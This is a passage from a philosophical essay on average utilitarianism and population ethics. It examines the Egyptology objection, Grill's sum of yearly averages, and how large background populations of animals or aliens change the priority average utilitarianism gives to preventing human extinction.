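The Egyptology objection doesn't depend on full separability. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, by Christian Tarsney, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, considers a view that objects to inequality between people who trade with each other or share a political community. On such a view, it might be worse to create someone who would be much worse off than the rest of her community. This violates full separability, but it isn't absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is. A weaker principle can explain the difference, namely that lives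 with no morally significant relation to those at stake shouldn't affect the ranking. The average view violates this principle too, because it counts every life that ever occurs.

Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* sets out an argument by Jeffrey Russell about risky options that also gives some reason to distrust the intuition in its most general form. A St Petersburg game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. One option starts the game if a coin lands heads and pays nothing otherwise. Another starts it on tails instead. The two are equally good. Now suppose that some unaffected part of the world, such as ancient Egypt, already contains value equal to whatever the first option would pay. The first option then brings the world's total to 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The second gives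 the same distribution with 2 in place of 0. The second is now plainly better, so the unaffected part of the world has changed the ranking.

This argument is awkward for anyone who says that distant events can never matter. But it relies on gambles with unlimited payoffs, and it does little to defend average utilitarianism when outcomes are certain. In those cases, Wilkinson still regards dependence on ancient Egypt as absurd.

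### Averaging only over lives we can affect

An obvious fix is to average only over lives in our causal future, meaning those our choices can affect. This excludes ancient Egyptians and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that it gives up the appealing idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. It is hard to see why improving only the part we can affect should count in an act's favour if the act makes the whole worse.

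The repair also gives people who share the theory conflicting aims. In an example based on work by Wlodek Rabinowicz, an earlier agent creates either a person at 0, whose life ends before the later agent acts, or a person at −1, who lives afterwards. The later agent then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. Each agent averages only over the lives she can still affect.

| Lives created | Average for the earlier agent | Average for the later agent |
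|---|---|---|
| One at 0, then one at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at 0, then three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at −1, then one at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One at −1, then three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later agent leaves that life out of her average and creates one person at 6. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later agent creates three people at 5 to raise the average. The earlier agent prefers an average of 3.5 to one of 3, so she creates the miserable person. Yet both agents would have preferred a person at 0 followed by three at 5. They have the same theory and perfect information, but one of them still creates a bad life to influence what the other does. A binding agreement might prevent this, but people in different centuries can't easily make one.

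### Summing the averages of each generation

Grill proposed his sum of yearly averages partly to avoid the Egyptology objection. The past stays in the calculation, but a child born today raises or lowers only this year's average, so how well the ancient Egyptians lived no longer affects whether the birth makes things better or worse.

On this view, if people born in each future year would average 10, another thousand years of humanity adds 10,000 and another million years adds 10 million, so extinction is worse the longer humanity would have lasted. The loss is the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people would have been born each year. Future lives also no longer need to be better than past ones to add value, because any year with a positive average adds some.

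A long enough future of barely good lives can therefore outweigh a shorter one of excellent lives. Grill calculates that five million years at welfare 1,000 would be worth no more than five billion years at welfare 1. He is inclined to accept this, but suggests that people who can't accept it could give extra weight to high yearly averages.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears argue that the view escapes only the literal version of the Egyptology objection. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider how her contemporaries in Egypt were doing, although neither people could know that the other existed. If animals count, a couple today might do well to avoid having a child in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, because the child would then have less effect on the average. Distant aliens count too, if they are born in the same year. According to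 special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant births fall in the same year, so the ranking of outcomes could depend on the observer's speed.

Grill anticipates part of this objection. He finds it implausible that the value of helping someone alive today should depend on how others fare, but he accepts this dependence for future people, whose lives may have value only collectively. He doesn't mind concluding that the benefit of a trust fund for someone born in 2207 is worth half as much if we later learn that the population will be twice as large as expected.

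That reply doesn't help with the most serious objection in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*. In the table, the same three people exist in both outcomes, but in outcome B, Person 2 is born later and everyone is worse off by 1.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Person 2 | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Person 3 | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
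| Average in period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average in period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Person 2 is below the average of the first period and above that of the second, so moving them from the first to the second raises both averages. Grill's view therefore ranks B above A, even though B is worse for everyone. The ordinary average falls from 21 to 20 and the total from 63 to 60, so the average and total views both rank A higher.

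The flaw affects what the view implies about extinction, because a longer history can count as better even when nobody benefits. Suppose the last million people will grow from frozen embryos, a possibility Grill mentions. They could be born over 100 years and have a welfare level of 10, or be born over 1,000 years and have one of 2. The sum of averages is 1,000 in the first case and 2,000 in the second, so the view implies that it would be better to postpone the end of humanity by making every one of them worse off.

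## How unreachable populations change the priority of preventing extinction

On the average view, discovering 100 trillion aliens at welfare 1 would shrink both the gain from humanity's survival and the gain from helping people alive today. Priorities depend on how these two gains compare.

Suppose we must choose between preventing extinction and giving each of the 10 billion people alive today one extra unit of welfare before humanity dies out. As in the earlier example, the 100 billion people who have lived so far have an average welfare of 1, and a trillion future people would have a welfare of 2.

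| | Gain from helping the living | Gain from survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens | 0.1 | 0.909 | 9 |
| 100 trillion aliens at 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |

If there are no aliens and humanity dies out now, people alive today are a tenth of everyone who ever exists, so helping them has a large effect on the average. If there are many aliens, people alive today are a tiny share of the total whether or not humanity survives. Discovering the aliens therefore makes humanity's survival about eleven times as important relative to helping people alive today. Both survival and helping people alive today would then raise the average only slightly, but this would matter only to someone who also cares about things other than the average, such as keeping promises.

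### From the average view to a critical level

Carl Shulman sketched this argument in a 2014 blog post, and Tarsney and Thomas, who credit him, later proved a general version. Suppose *p* lives are beyond our reach and we can add *n* lives whose average welfare is higher by *w*. Adding them raises the overall average by *wn* / (*n* + *p*), which is also the formula for the loss from extinction. While *n* is much smaller than *p*, doubling *n* nearly doubles the gain, but further lives add little once *n* is much larger than *p*.

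Counting past animals makes *p* very large. If *p* is 10¹⁷, a future of 10¹⁷ people raises the average five million times as much as one more generation of 10¹⁰ people. If we count only the 10¹¹ past humans, the long future raises the average 11 times as much as the single generation.

Tarsney and Thomas's theorem concerns the background population, the lives that exist at the same welfare levels whatever we choose. If it is large enough, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view does, with the background's average welfare as the critical level. The derivation is short:

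1. Let the background contain *Z* lives with average welfare *c*. By the same formula, an option that adds *X* lives with average welfare *x* changes the average by *X*(*x* − *c*) / (*Z* + *X*). The numerator is their value on a critical-level view with level *c*.
2. A second option that adds *Y* lives with average welfare *y* changes the average by *Y*(*y* − *c*) / (*Z* + *Y*).
3. If *Z* is far larger than *X* and *Y*, the two denominators are almost equal, so the option with the larger numerator is better.

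The average view and the critical-level view also come to agree about how many times better one change is than another. In the example with aliens, the critical level is about 1. Survival adds a trillion lives, each one unit above that level, and the benefit to the living adds 10 billion units. Survival is therefore 100 times better than the benefit to the living on the critical-level view, compared with 99 times better on the average view.

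How large the background must be to change the ranking depends on the options. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people at welfare 1. We can either raise them to 2 or leave them at 1 and create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average view favours the first option however many people the second would add. But if the second would add 10¹⁷ people, a background of about 3.3 billion lives at 0 makes the options equally good, and any larger background at 0 makes the second better. So a background much smaller than the future population can change the ranking, although the ratios match those of the critical-level view only when the background is much larger than the future population.

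### What a lower risk is worth

We rarely get to choose between certain extinction and certain survival, so Tarsney and Thomas ask how much present welfare is worth giving up for a small cut in the risk of existential catastrophe. In their model, the present generation and the background population exist whatever happens, and the future population exists only if there is no catastrophe. They lower the risk slightly and reduce the present generation's average welfare until the new prospect is exactly as good as the old one. The exchange rate is the welfare given up divided by the reduction in risk.

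On a critical-level view, the rate is the number of future people per present person, multiplied by how far future welfare exceeds the critical level. On the average view, the rate is the difference between average welfare with and without survival, divided by the amount that one extra unit of welfare for every living person adds to the expected average.

The figures below assume 10¹⁰ present people with a welfare of 1 each, 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 each, a background population with an average welfare of 0, and a 50% risk of catastrophe. The last column shows how large a cut in risk would justify giving up 2% of present welfare.

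| View and background | Exchange rate | Cut in risk worth 2% of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Average view, no background | about 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Average view, 10¹³ lives | about 4,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Average view, 10²⁰ lives | about 2 × 10⁷ | 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level view (level 0), any background | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 in a billion |

With no background population, the present generation is the whole population if catastrophe strikes, so a sacrifice of 0.02 per person lowers the average by 0.02. If humanity survives, present people are only one in ten million, and the same sacrifice lowers the average by two billionths. Their welfare therefore has almost no effect on the average unless catastrophe strikes. Oddly, this means that if the initial risk were 1% instead of 50%, the exchange rate would be about 100 instead of 2, because present welfare would have only a 1% chance of affecting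 the average much. On the total view, the rate doesn't depend on the initial risk.

With 10¹³ background lives, present people are a small minority even after a catastrophe, and a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth 0.4% of their welfare, a rate of about 4,000 to one. Having ten times as many future people would barely change this rate, but a tenfold increase in background lives would raise it to about 40,000 to one.

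With 10²⁰ background lives, the future population is also a small minority, so its size matters on the average view much as it does on the total view. Ten times as many future people would make the rate almost ten times as high. This stops being true once future lives outnumber background lives. Tarsney and Thomas cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread through space, perhaps made up of digital minds, could support 10⁵² lives. The rate would then be about 4 × 10¹⁰ on the average view and 2 × 10⁴² on the total view.

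The background population can also determine whether survival is good at all. If future people would have a welfare level of 0.5, the rate with no background is about −1, so extinction is better even though it prevents good lives. With 10¹³ background lives at welfare level 0, the rate is about 1,000, so survival is better. Including past animals with nearly neutral lives would therefore remove the implication that extinction is better in this case, which is one of the average view's least attractive implications.

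### How large is the real background?

At least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive today. Tarsney and Thomas assume similar numbers in the past and an annual death rate of one in ten, which is probably far too low. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. The same calculation for 10¹³ vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. The figure of 10¹⁷ future humans comes from supposing that 10 billion people at a time live for a century each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years.

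Arguably, a mouse shouldn't count as a whole individual in the average. If it counts as a fiftieth of one, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, the mammal estimate falls to about 10¹⁶. Weighting animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³, the basis for the middle figure in the table. Tarsney and Thomas reply that such weights seem to conflict with impartiality, and that the background is still much larger than the present generation. If we leave out animals completely and past humans averaged 1, the exchange rate is about 22, which is higher than with no background but far below the total view's 20 million.

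Averaging only over lives we can affect wouldn't remove the whole background population either. Tarsney and Thomas expect most of our choices to have little effect on how many wild animals live at each welfare level over the next century, and they estimate that there are at least 10¹² mammals. If these mammals have a welfare level of 0, the rate is about 400.

This reply is weaker for extinction, because humans have a large effect on wildlife. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that the total mass of wild mammals halved during the twentieth century. At present numbers, another billion years would bring 10¹⁹ wild mammals, a hundred times the human population in the model. If their average welfare equals the background average, their number hardly matters. But if the background population is very large and their average welfare is 0.02 above its average of 0, they contribute as much as all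 the future humans. The model leaves out any effect of human survival on animals.

Aliens could make the background even larger. The whole universe is at least 150 times the size of the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, more than 99% of it is out of reach. A thousand civilisations with 10¹⁷ lives each would account for the 10²⁰ in the table. But such civilisations may not exist. Mogensen notes that the observable universe may contain 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, most of them older than Earth, yet we see no sign of life on any of them. One explanation is that complex animals are common but technological civilisations are extremely rare, in which case the background would consist mostly of animals.

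An averager can't resolve this uncertainty by using her best guess about the size of the background. Tarsney and Thomas extend their result to risky choices only when the background is certain to be large. Suppose she is 99% confident that there are 10²⁰ background lives and thinks there is a 1% chance of only 10¹³. If she maximizes the expected average, her exchange rate is about 4,400, not 20 million. If she instead gives the 1% to the hypothesis that no animal has any welfare and only past humans count, the rate drops to about 26. Hypotheses with few individuals get most of the weight, which is the same distortion Tarsney found in ordinary good deeds.

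That seems to be the most serious limit on the argument from past animals. Few people are more than 99% sure that mice and fish have welfare, and the rate depends mainly on the smallest background that an averager takes seriously. Thomas's rule, which divides expected total welfare by the expected number of individuals, would keep the rate close to 20 million. But as we saw, that rule can favour an option that is certain to be worse.

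### If the background is happier than the future

A large background population makes human survival more important, but it doesn't guarantee that survival is good. The figures so far assume that background lives have an average welfare of 0, which is plausible if most of them belong to small animals that die young. If most belong to advanced aliens, Tarsney and Thomas think the average could be very high, very low or anything in between.

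If 10²⁰ background lives have an average welfare of 3 and future people would have a welfare of 2, the exchange rate is about −10⁷. An average utilitarian should then accept a 1% loss of present welfare to *raise* the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. On the total view, the same future is an enormous gain.

If aliens resemble us, the human future would barely change the average. For example, if a thousand civilisations have 10¹⁷ lives each at welfare 2, just as ours would, the background average is 2 and the exchange rate is close to zero. Mogensen points out that if we expect life elsewhere to resemble life on Earth, we should compare it with Earth's whole history, including what is still to come. So a background population large enough to rival our future one might also have a similar average welfare, which would remove most of the reason to care about our future.

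The average could also be negative. Mogensen finds it far from absurd that wild animals' lives are bad on average, since most die soon after birth. Humanity's survival could then be an improvement even if future human lives were not worth living, because they could still raise the average. This is Parfit's Hell Three applied to natural history. Some people may find this easier to accept than philosophers do. In a survey by Mogensen and colleagues, people tended to favour adding unhappy lives that raised the average when they compared particular populations. When asked about the idea in the abstract, they leaned slightly against it, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral.

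### Improving a long future

The long-term future might deserve priority even if adding people has no value. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the best options in some of today's most important decisions are those with the best long-run effects, and that this holds on several views in population ethics. Greaves said in 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* that we could plausibly affect how well people live over a very long time without changing how many people there are.

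If the number of lives is fixed, the average and total views rank outcomes the same way. Raising the welfare of 10¹⁷ future people by 0.01 units each does 100,000 times as much good as raising that of 10¹⁰ present people by one unit each, regardless of how many aliens there are or how well they live. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, compares a great present followed by an okay future with an okay present followed by a great future. When future people are much more numerous, the second has a higher total, a higher average and less inequality. Anyone who prefers the first must think that something else matters, such as whether the people who benefit would have existed anyway.

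But the agreement breaks down when survival is uncertain. With a 50% risk of extinction and no background, the improvement of 0.01 adds only 0.005 to the expected average. Giving each present person the unit adds 0.5, because they might be the only people who ever live, so the averager should help them instead. With 10¹³ background lives at 0, improving the future is about 10 times as good as helping the present, and with 10²⁰ it is about 50,000 times as good. So for an averager who maximizes the expected average, the argument from quality also needs a large background, unless extinction is very unlikely.

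The expected number of future people is also a poor guide to the expected average when it comes from a small chance of a vast future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years is enough to make the expected number of future lives 10¹⁴. With 10¹³ background lives at welfare level 0, a certain future of 10¹⁴ people at level 2 would raise the average by about 1.8, while a 0.1% chance of 10¹⁷ such people would raise the expected average by only about 0.002.

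The case for putting extinction first can also be challenged on cost. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden answer no for standard population models. An exchange rate gives the value of a given cut in risk, but not the cost of achieving it or what else the money could do.

### Giving the total view some weight

An averager may also give priority to preventing extinction because she isn't certain that the average view is true. If she weights the theories by her credence in them, as Greaves and Ord discuss, she needs a common scale to compare them. Suppose one unit of welfare for every living person counts equally on both views. With no background population, the exchange rate is 2 on the average view and 20 million on the total view. If she gives the total view a credence of 1%, her combined rate is about 200,000.

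Greaves and Ord use the same kind of matching to compare the total view with a view on which future people don't count. They suppose that humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion people per century, and that giving up 0.1% of present welfare would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. The total view's case for the sacrifice is then 99 times as strong as the other view's case against it, so a credence of just over 1% in the total view is enough to favor the sacrifice.

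The conclusion depends on how we compare the theories' stakes. Greaves and Ord give the example of 4 people at 50 and 16 people at 25. The second population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so someone equally confident in both views seems to have reason to prefer the second. But we can multiply all the average view's values by a million without changing how it ranks populations, and then the same reasoning favors the first. Several philosophers, including Broome, have denied that such comparisons between theories are possible. Others would give each theory an equal range of values. Greaves and Ord say that it is much harder for the total view to dominate on such approaches.

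A different worry is that the method lets an improbable theory determine our choices just because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful should not outweigh near certainty that it is terrible. They think the total view is different, since nobody who knows the field should give it a credence below about 1%. In their view, relying on it to reduce the risk of extinction is more like insuring a house.

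Someone who takes critical-level views seriously may get the opposite result. Dividing her credence among several such views works like accepting a single view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. If she is equally confident in the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and in a view with a critical level of 5, the effective level is 2.5. A vast future of lives at welfare level 2 then counts as a vast loss.

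When the background population is happy, whether an averager should favour survival depends on the scale used to compare the average and total views. Suppose again that 10²⁰ background lives average 3 and the future would be at 2. If a unit for every living person counts equally on both theories, the average view's rate is about −10 million and the total view's is 20 million, so the averager should favour survival only if her credence in the total view is above one third. If one unit of average welfare is worth 10¹¹ units of total welfare, as in the earlier example, survival loses about 10⁸ units on the average view and gains 2 × 10¹⁷ on the total view, so a credence of 1% in the total view is easily enough.
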